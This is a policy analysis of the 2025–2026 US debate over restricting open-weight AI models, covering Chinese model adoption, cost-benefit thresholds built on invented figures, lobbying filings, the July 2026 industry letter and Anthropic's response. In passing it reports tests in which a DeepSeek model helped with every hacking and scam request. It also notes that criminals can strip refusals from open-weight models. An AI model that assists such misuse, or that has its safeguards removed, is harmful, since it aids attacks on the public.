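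If the United States restricted its own open-weight models, it would lose influence. Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads grew from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to an April article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). After the June order, former US official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would lean further towards Chinese open-weight models (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

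Free weights don't make a country fully independent, because it still needs chips, data centres, engineers and the next version of the model. An article in Lawfare compares China's AI exports with its earlier telecoms exports. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power over its own network. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates how dependent open weights leave a country, since a government can copy a model to another company's computers much more easily than it can replace a phone network.

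Beijing's draft export controls exposed the other weakness, which is that foreign users can keep the models they have downloaded but can't make China publish new ones. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times that losing access could hurt the start-ups and research institutions that rely on these models even more than it hurt China's own industry. Vivek Chilukuri discussed the consequences for other countries' sovereignty in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month. A country that chose Chinese weights to escape dependence on Washington may also depend on Beijing to keep allowing new releases.

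### How published analyses weigh the two sides

Few analyses compare the downsides of restriction with the harm it might prevent, and none of those below measures both in the same units. Their conclusions differ largely because their assumptions differ.

| Analysis | Main benefits of openness it counts | What it leaves out | Assumption that drives its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | Research, innovation, access for small firms | The size and probability of the harms | The government can spot new dangers in time to act |
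| Özcan and colleagues | Research and wider access | A price for the models it would keep private | Testers can tell which models are safe to publish |
| Brookings | Competition, local use, American influence | Any estimate of harm | Restrictions would hand leadership in open models to other countries |
| Frank | Savings for start-ups, security research | Any estimate of harm from cyberattacks | The main obstacles to building weapons lie outside AI, and foreign models will stay available |
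| AI Frontiers | Trust, adaptation, privacy, less dependence on a few firms | Harm that arrives before the evidence does | People who want a restriction must prove the danger first |

NTIA listed the arguments for and against each policy and recommended monitoring. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau reached a similar judgement in January 2025, when it exempted published weights from a new rule because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Both judgements were defensible at the time, but neither agency gave numbers, so it is hard to say how much more capable models would have to become to justify reversing them.

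Özcan and colleagues compare their restricted tier to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which share health records only with approved researchers. Their approach could preserve much of the models' scientific value, but it would not help those without approval, such as a start-up in Nairobi. They acknowledge that some models might eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

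Frank's case against restrictions relies on foreign models remaining available. If they do, an American restriction would prevent little misuse, but users would also lose little, because they could download the foreign models too. An analyst can't assume that only criminals will easily find a substitute. Lindy's savings, for example, came from a Chinese model. The remaining harm would be to American developers and American influence, which is closer to Brookings' argument.

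Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and blames those tariffs for higher prices and less innovation. CNAS (2026), however, argues in an August article that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. It also cites government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That difference matters for casual misuse, but much less for determined criminals, who can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model.

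AI Frontiers and Özcan et al. both accept that nobody has seen catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. AI Frontiers concludes that models should be open by default, while Özcan et al. warn that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. They are closer on procedure, since AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside testing as long as the developer then decided whether to release the model.

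The case for caution is strongest where mistakes are permanent. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that regulators without reliable tests will sometimes clear a dangerous model, which will then spread around the world. Once thousands of copies exist, the release can't be undone. A government that wrongly blocks a model can still allow it a year later, though users will have lost a year's benefit.

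It is hard to tell how much funding influences these positions. The US government paid for NTIA's work. Brookings says it has "a diverse array of funders" and that its authors' views are their own, while Frank's essay and the AI Frontiers commentary name no funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given heavily to AI safety, supported an earlier CNAS report, Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), but that doesn't show who paid for the think tank's 2026 articles. Companies use many of the same arguments in their lobbying, where their interest is easier to see.

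### A break-even sum

The benefits of openness arrive every day and many of them appear on invoices. The worst harms might never happen, and experts don't agree on their probability. A simple rule shows how much depends on that disagreement. A restriction is worth its cost, on average, if:

**yearly cost < reduction in the yearly probability of the harm × size of the harm**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. The restriction is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points ($2 billion divided by $500 billion).

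If the probability of disaster was only 0.3% a year without a restriction, even a perfect restriction would cost more than it saved. If it was 1%, the restriction would have to reduce it by more than 40%. Whether it could do so depends partly on how much misuse is stopped by the APIs that people would turn to instead. In the earlier invented example, in which one developer withheld its model, the restriction denied equivalent capability to 46% of attempts at misuse when APIs stopped 90% of the attempts that reached them, and to 30% when they stopped 50%. The table assumes that the annual probability of disaster starts at 1% and falls by the same percentage.

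| Attempts that APIs stop | Fall in yearly probability | Average harm prevented each year | Result after the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.46 points | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion gain |
| 50% | 0.30 points | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion loss |

The restriction is worthwhile only if APIs are well secured. Better economic data would not settle the matter, because two people could agree that the cost was $2 billion and still disagree about whether the probability was 0.1% or 5%.

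A restriction that passes this test may still be a worse choice than another policy. Frank argues that Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly. If screening DNA orders cost $500 million a year and lowered the probability by 0.3 points (both figures are also invented), each tenth of a point would cost about $170 million, compared with at least $430 million for the restriction in the table. In that case, a government should fund the screening first and then assess how much risk is left for a restriction to remove.

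The rule also treats a small chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than losing the expected amount for sure. Most homeowners see risk differently, and pay more for insurance than they would lose on average without it. A society might also reasonably pay somewhat more than the break-even price to avoid a catastrophe, particularly one that killed people.

### A general ban and a narrow limit

A ban on all open-weight models would cost far more than a limit on the few most capable, and it might prevent only slightly more catastrophic harm. With the same $500 billion disaster and more invented costs, the thresholds would be:

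| Restriction | Yearly cost | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all new open-weight models | $20 billion | 4 percentage points |
| Limit on the few most capable | $2 billion | 0.4 percentage points |
| Three-month delay for those few | $0.5 billion | 0.1 percentage points |

NTIA wrote in 2024 that targeted restrictions might have fewer of these drawbacks than broad ones. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A limit on releasing the largest models would leave the small ones available for laptops, drones and most companies' routine work. It would also leave available the small image generators that offenders use to make sexual images of children, so it could be justified only by preventing other crimes.

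A narrow limit would be a burden mainly on safety researchers who need to study the most capable models and on governments that want one of their own. Approved access could help the researchers, but it would do less for a foreign government, which would still depend on another country's permission.

The burden of a restriction would also change over time. If the limit stayed fixed at today's level of ability, it would cover more models each year until it resembled a general ban. Raising the limit with the frontier would keep the burden small, but would eventually allow the release of every model the limit had once blocked. A regulator could avoid both problems by raising the limit only when defences had improved enough, though it would need a good way to measure those defences.

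Restrictions would protect much more, but also do much more harm, if China imposed a limit too. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see China moving towards a system in which basic models would be released freely, advanced ones reviewed and the most sensitive kept in the country. If the US and China both withheld their best models, criminals would have far fewer substitutes, but so would India, Brazil and every other country that had hoped to avoid depending on either power.

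## Who has lobbied for and against restrictions

Most companies that lobby over open weights stand to gain or lose money from the outcome. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false.

### Lobbying filings

A company that lobbies the US federal government must report each quarter what it spent, which subjects and bills its lobbyists raised, and which offices they contacted. It doesn't have to state its position. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter and Nvidia's filing (2026) for the first quarter both list two bills on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Anthropic wants the government to stop sales of powerful chips to China and Nvidia wants to make those sales, but the filings don't show this disagreement.

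The sums are also hard to interpret because each company reports a single total for all subjects and can choose among three definitions of lobbying when calculating it.

| Company | Quarter | Total | Names open models? | Other subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Third, 2025 | $1.3 million | Yes, "open-source AI" | Digital assets, tax, financial technology |
| Nvidia | First, 2026 | $1.29 million | No | Chip exports, energy, AI in general |
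| Anthropic | Second, 2026 | Nearly $2 million | No | Export controls, distillation, military procurement |

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Its figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and Anthropic's total from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's lobbyists may well have discussed open-weight models without naming them, because they listed distillation as a subject and contacted the Commerce and Treasury departments, the two that could restrict Chinese models.

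Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that went to lobbying on open weights. Its first-quarter filing also covered privacy, encryption and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

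Estimates of how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying in the second quarter differ. A 22% rise to $7.5 million implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together and puts Nvidia below Anthropic, so by its figures the total is at most about $5.2 million. The higher figure may include payments to outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports.

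Firms can also influence policy without spending much. White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government when they are considering a move on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). A lobbying filing can show that a firm contacted the White House, but not which of them initiated the contact.

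### Positions in 2024 and 2025

Letters and consultation replies are more useful than filings because a company has to take a side in them. When NTIA asked for comments on open weights in early 2024, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz argued against restrictions. OpenAI supported both open releases and API access, but pointed out that it could cut off state-backed hackers because they were using its API.

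Developers of both open and closed models opposed California's SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Critics such as Meta said the bill would make developers afraid to publish weights, while OpenAI mainly argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, and in August it told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By then legislators had limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although his company xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model that March.

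OpenAI came closest to asking for a ban in March 2025, when it sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It described DeepSeek as state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese-made models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. A spokesperson then said the company did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek. She said OpenAI meant that countries wanting American chips should keep risky Chinese technology out of their data centres. In August 2025, OpenAI released its own open-weight models, called gpt-oss.

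### The July 2026 letter

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025. That would have required American companies to get a licence before using their models.

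On July 22, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline went further than OpenAI's spokesperson, who told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models, without explaining how the framework would treat open ones.

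Two days later, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. The model developers among the first signatories were Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection. Tom's Hardware noted that all five already published weights.

The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. It calls on the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It defends distillation as a common technique and supports narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. It does not mention China, although the proposals that prompted it were about Chinese models.

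On the same day, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported a more direct appeal from the new Little Tech Association. Nearly 200 start-ups and other companies, including the investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned President Trump that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic.

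That forecast is hard to check. Start-ups could have switched to American open-weight models, but these were weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index of general ability, while Kimi K2.6, an older model than K3, scored 53.9. A ban would therefore have left many start-ups to choose between a worse model and a more expensive one. Some might have failed, but the figure of "hundreds" looks like a guess.

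OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of Nvidia's letter, and their absence soon became the main story, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* on the technology blog Techdirt (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, but Anthropic still hadn't signed by August 3. By then more than 270 organisations had, according to Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

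### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement published by the company on July 27 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

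Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for war or repression. The most dangerous such model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army, in which case it would make no difference whether other models had open weights. He also fears that powerful models will be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, a risk he thinks open weights may increase.

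Instead of a ban, he asked the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He rejected its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. He thought testing should settle such questions before release.

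### Would compulsory tests amount to a ban?

Two days later, Masnick accused Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban on open-weight models while wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". He considers distillation a way of learning from another model, not theft, and finds Anthropic's complaint about it hypocritical because the company had paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also predicted that American restrictions would lead the world's developers to build on Chinese models.

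A similar objection applies to compulsory tests, because an open-weight model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passed. Suppose two companies each train a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The company with the closed model can show the tester the safeguards built into its service, but the company releasing open weights has none. If failing the test blocks release, only the closed model reaches the public.

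For models that capable, a compulsory test could therefore work as a ban on open release. But the test is meant to block models that would help novices make a virus, and the weaker models that most start-ups use would be exempt. The objection is much stronger if the threshold is low, or if testers are slow or fail models on the mere possibility of harm. In his statement, Amodei doesn't give a threshold or explain what should happen to a model that fails, but he argues that the risk of open weights "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and mentions the research on training dangerous abilities into separate parts of a model.

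Amodei acknowledges that the tests would also have to cover Chinese developers to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress. A company hoping to use the government against open-weight rivals would probably have asked for a power that was easier to use. But a court might find the risk more imminent for a model that nobody could withdraw, so the same standard could still restrict open releases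 more than closed ones.

### What each company sells

The companies' positions mostly fit their businesses.

| Company or group | How it makes money from AI | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to people who train or run models | Organised the letter |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Rent out servers and sell access to open-weight and closed models | Signed |
| Meta | Uses AI in its advertising business; publishes some models and keeps others closed | Signed |
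| OpenAI and Google | Sell access to closed models; have also published weights | Signed after a few days |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models; has published no weights | Did not sign; opposed a ban and asked for compulsory tests |
| Little Tech Association | Its members build products on models they can download | Opposed a ban on Chinese models |

Nvidia also sells chips to closed providers, but Google and Amazon design their own chips and rent them to other AI companies. Nvidia is safer with thousands of customers running open-weight models than with a few large customers that could stop buying from it. Cloud companies earn money whichever kind of model a customer runs. Amazon and Google have mixed interests, since they signed the letter but also own stakes in Anthropic.

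OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain by financial interest, because both companies earn far more from closed models than from open ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Anthropic was the only one left defending a business model that all three still depend on. But signing committed OpenAI and Google to very little, because the letter opposes "premature" restrictions and a signatory can later decide that a restriction is no longer premature.

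Companies' statements are most informative when they don't help the company making them. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition while doing nothing about criminals. The letter's signatories admitted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. Both admissions are consistent with evidence from researchers who have no commercial interest in the matter.

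Claims that serve a company's interests need outside evidence. The letter's argument that defenders need open models has some support from the July break-in, which Hugging Face staff needed an open-weight model to investigate. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, but bought it after that episode. One case doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

### The charge of regulatory capture

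David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that extra scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep out smaller rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that the argument continued in August, when Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices known for long queues. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker gave a second-hand account of Amodei's confidence in Anthropic's lead. Amodei responded with a long post on X defending the company's approach to regulation.

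Baker's story is weak evidence because he was repeating what other people had told him. The companies' written requests are better evidence.

OpenAI's proposals of March 2025 are the best evidence for the charge. OpenAI singled out a fast-growing rival, and a ban on Chinese models would have helped the company whether or not it made anyone safer. Its other actions fit the charge badly, since it opposed SB 1047, published gpt-oss and signed the July letter. Google also opposed SB 1047 and signed the letter.

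Anthropic's record is more consistent. It gave qualified support to SB 1047, and in 2026 it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports on the results, and penalties for companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, according to Axios. The stricter bill would have applied to Anthropic's own models, so the company was willing to accept the same compliance costs it wanted to impose on others. But a large company can bear those costs more easily than a small one, which is what worries Sacks. Exempting less capable models would reduce that problem for start-ups but not for a developer like Moonshot.

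Anthropic would also gain from its other two requests. Chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic, one of the largest. Action against distillation would protect its revenue directly. Both measures would probably reduce the number of strong open-weight models, because most of them come from China, even though neither measure restricts open weights as such.

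The public record therefore suggests that Anthropic, and at times OpenAI, have asked for rules that would hurt some open-weight rivals more than themselves. It doesn't support the broader claim that closed developers as a group want to ban open-weight models. The companies' motives may be sincere, commercial or both, but Congress could judge the rules without knowing which. It could ask whether a proposed test measures a real danger, whether small developers can afford it, and whether someone independent of the large companies sets the threshold.

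### Whether industry won the August exemption

On August 4, 11 days after Nvidia's letter, the White House showed companies its review framework, which left out open-weight models. MacCarthy says the exclusion "seems to have stemmed in part" from the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The timing is consistent with this, and the administration had reason to listen to a coalition that included most of the American technology industry.

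But the letter didn't request an exemption from testing. It opposed prohibitions and sweeping restrictions, and praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". If the campaign did produce the exemption, either it won more than the letter requested or some companies asked for more in private. Public filings can't settle this because they don't record what lobbyists ask for.

The administration also had its own reasons. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, published a year before the letter, encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, and a review that delayed Meta but not Moonshot would have worked against that goal. The order behind the framework was dated June 3, so officials had presumably done much of the drafting before Kimi K3 came out.

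The campaign probably had more effect on the threatened ban, which was its target. Mozilla, which signed the letter, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". But officials had other reasons to hesitate, such as the difficulty of enforcing a ban on files people had already downloaded.

A draft of the framework from before July 24 would be the best evidence of whether industry pressure changed how it treated open-weight models. If the draft covered them and the August version didn't, industry pressure would be the most likely explanation. If the draft had already left them out, the companies were claiming credit for a decision that officials had made without them. The administration had not released even the final text by September.
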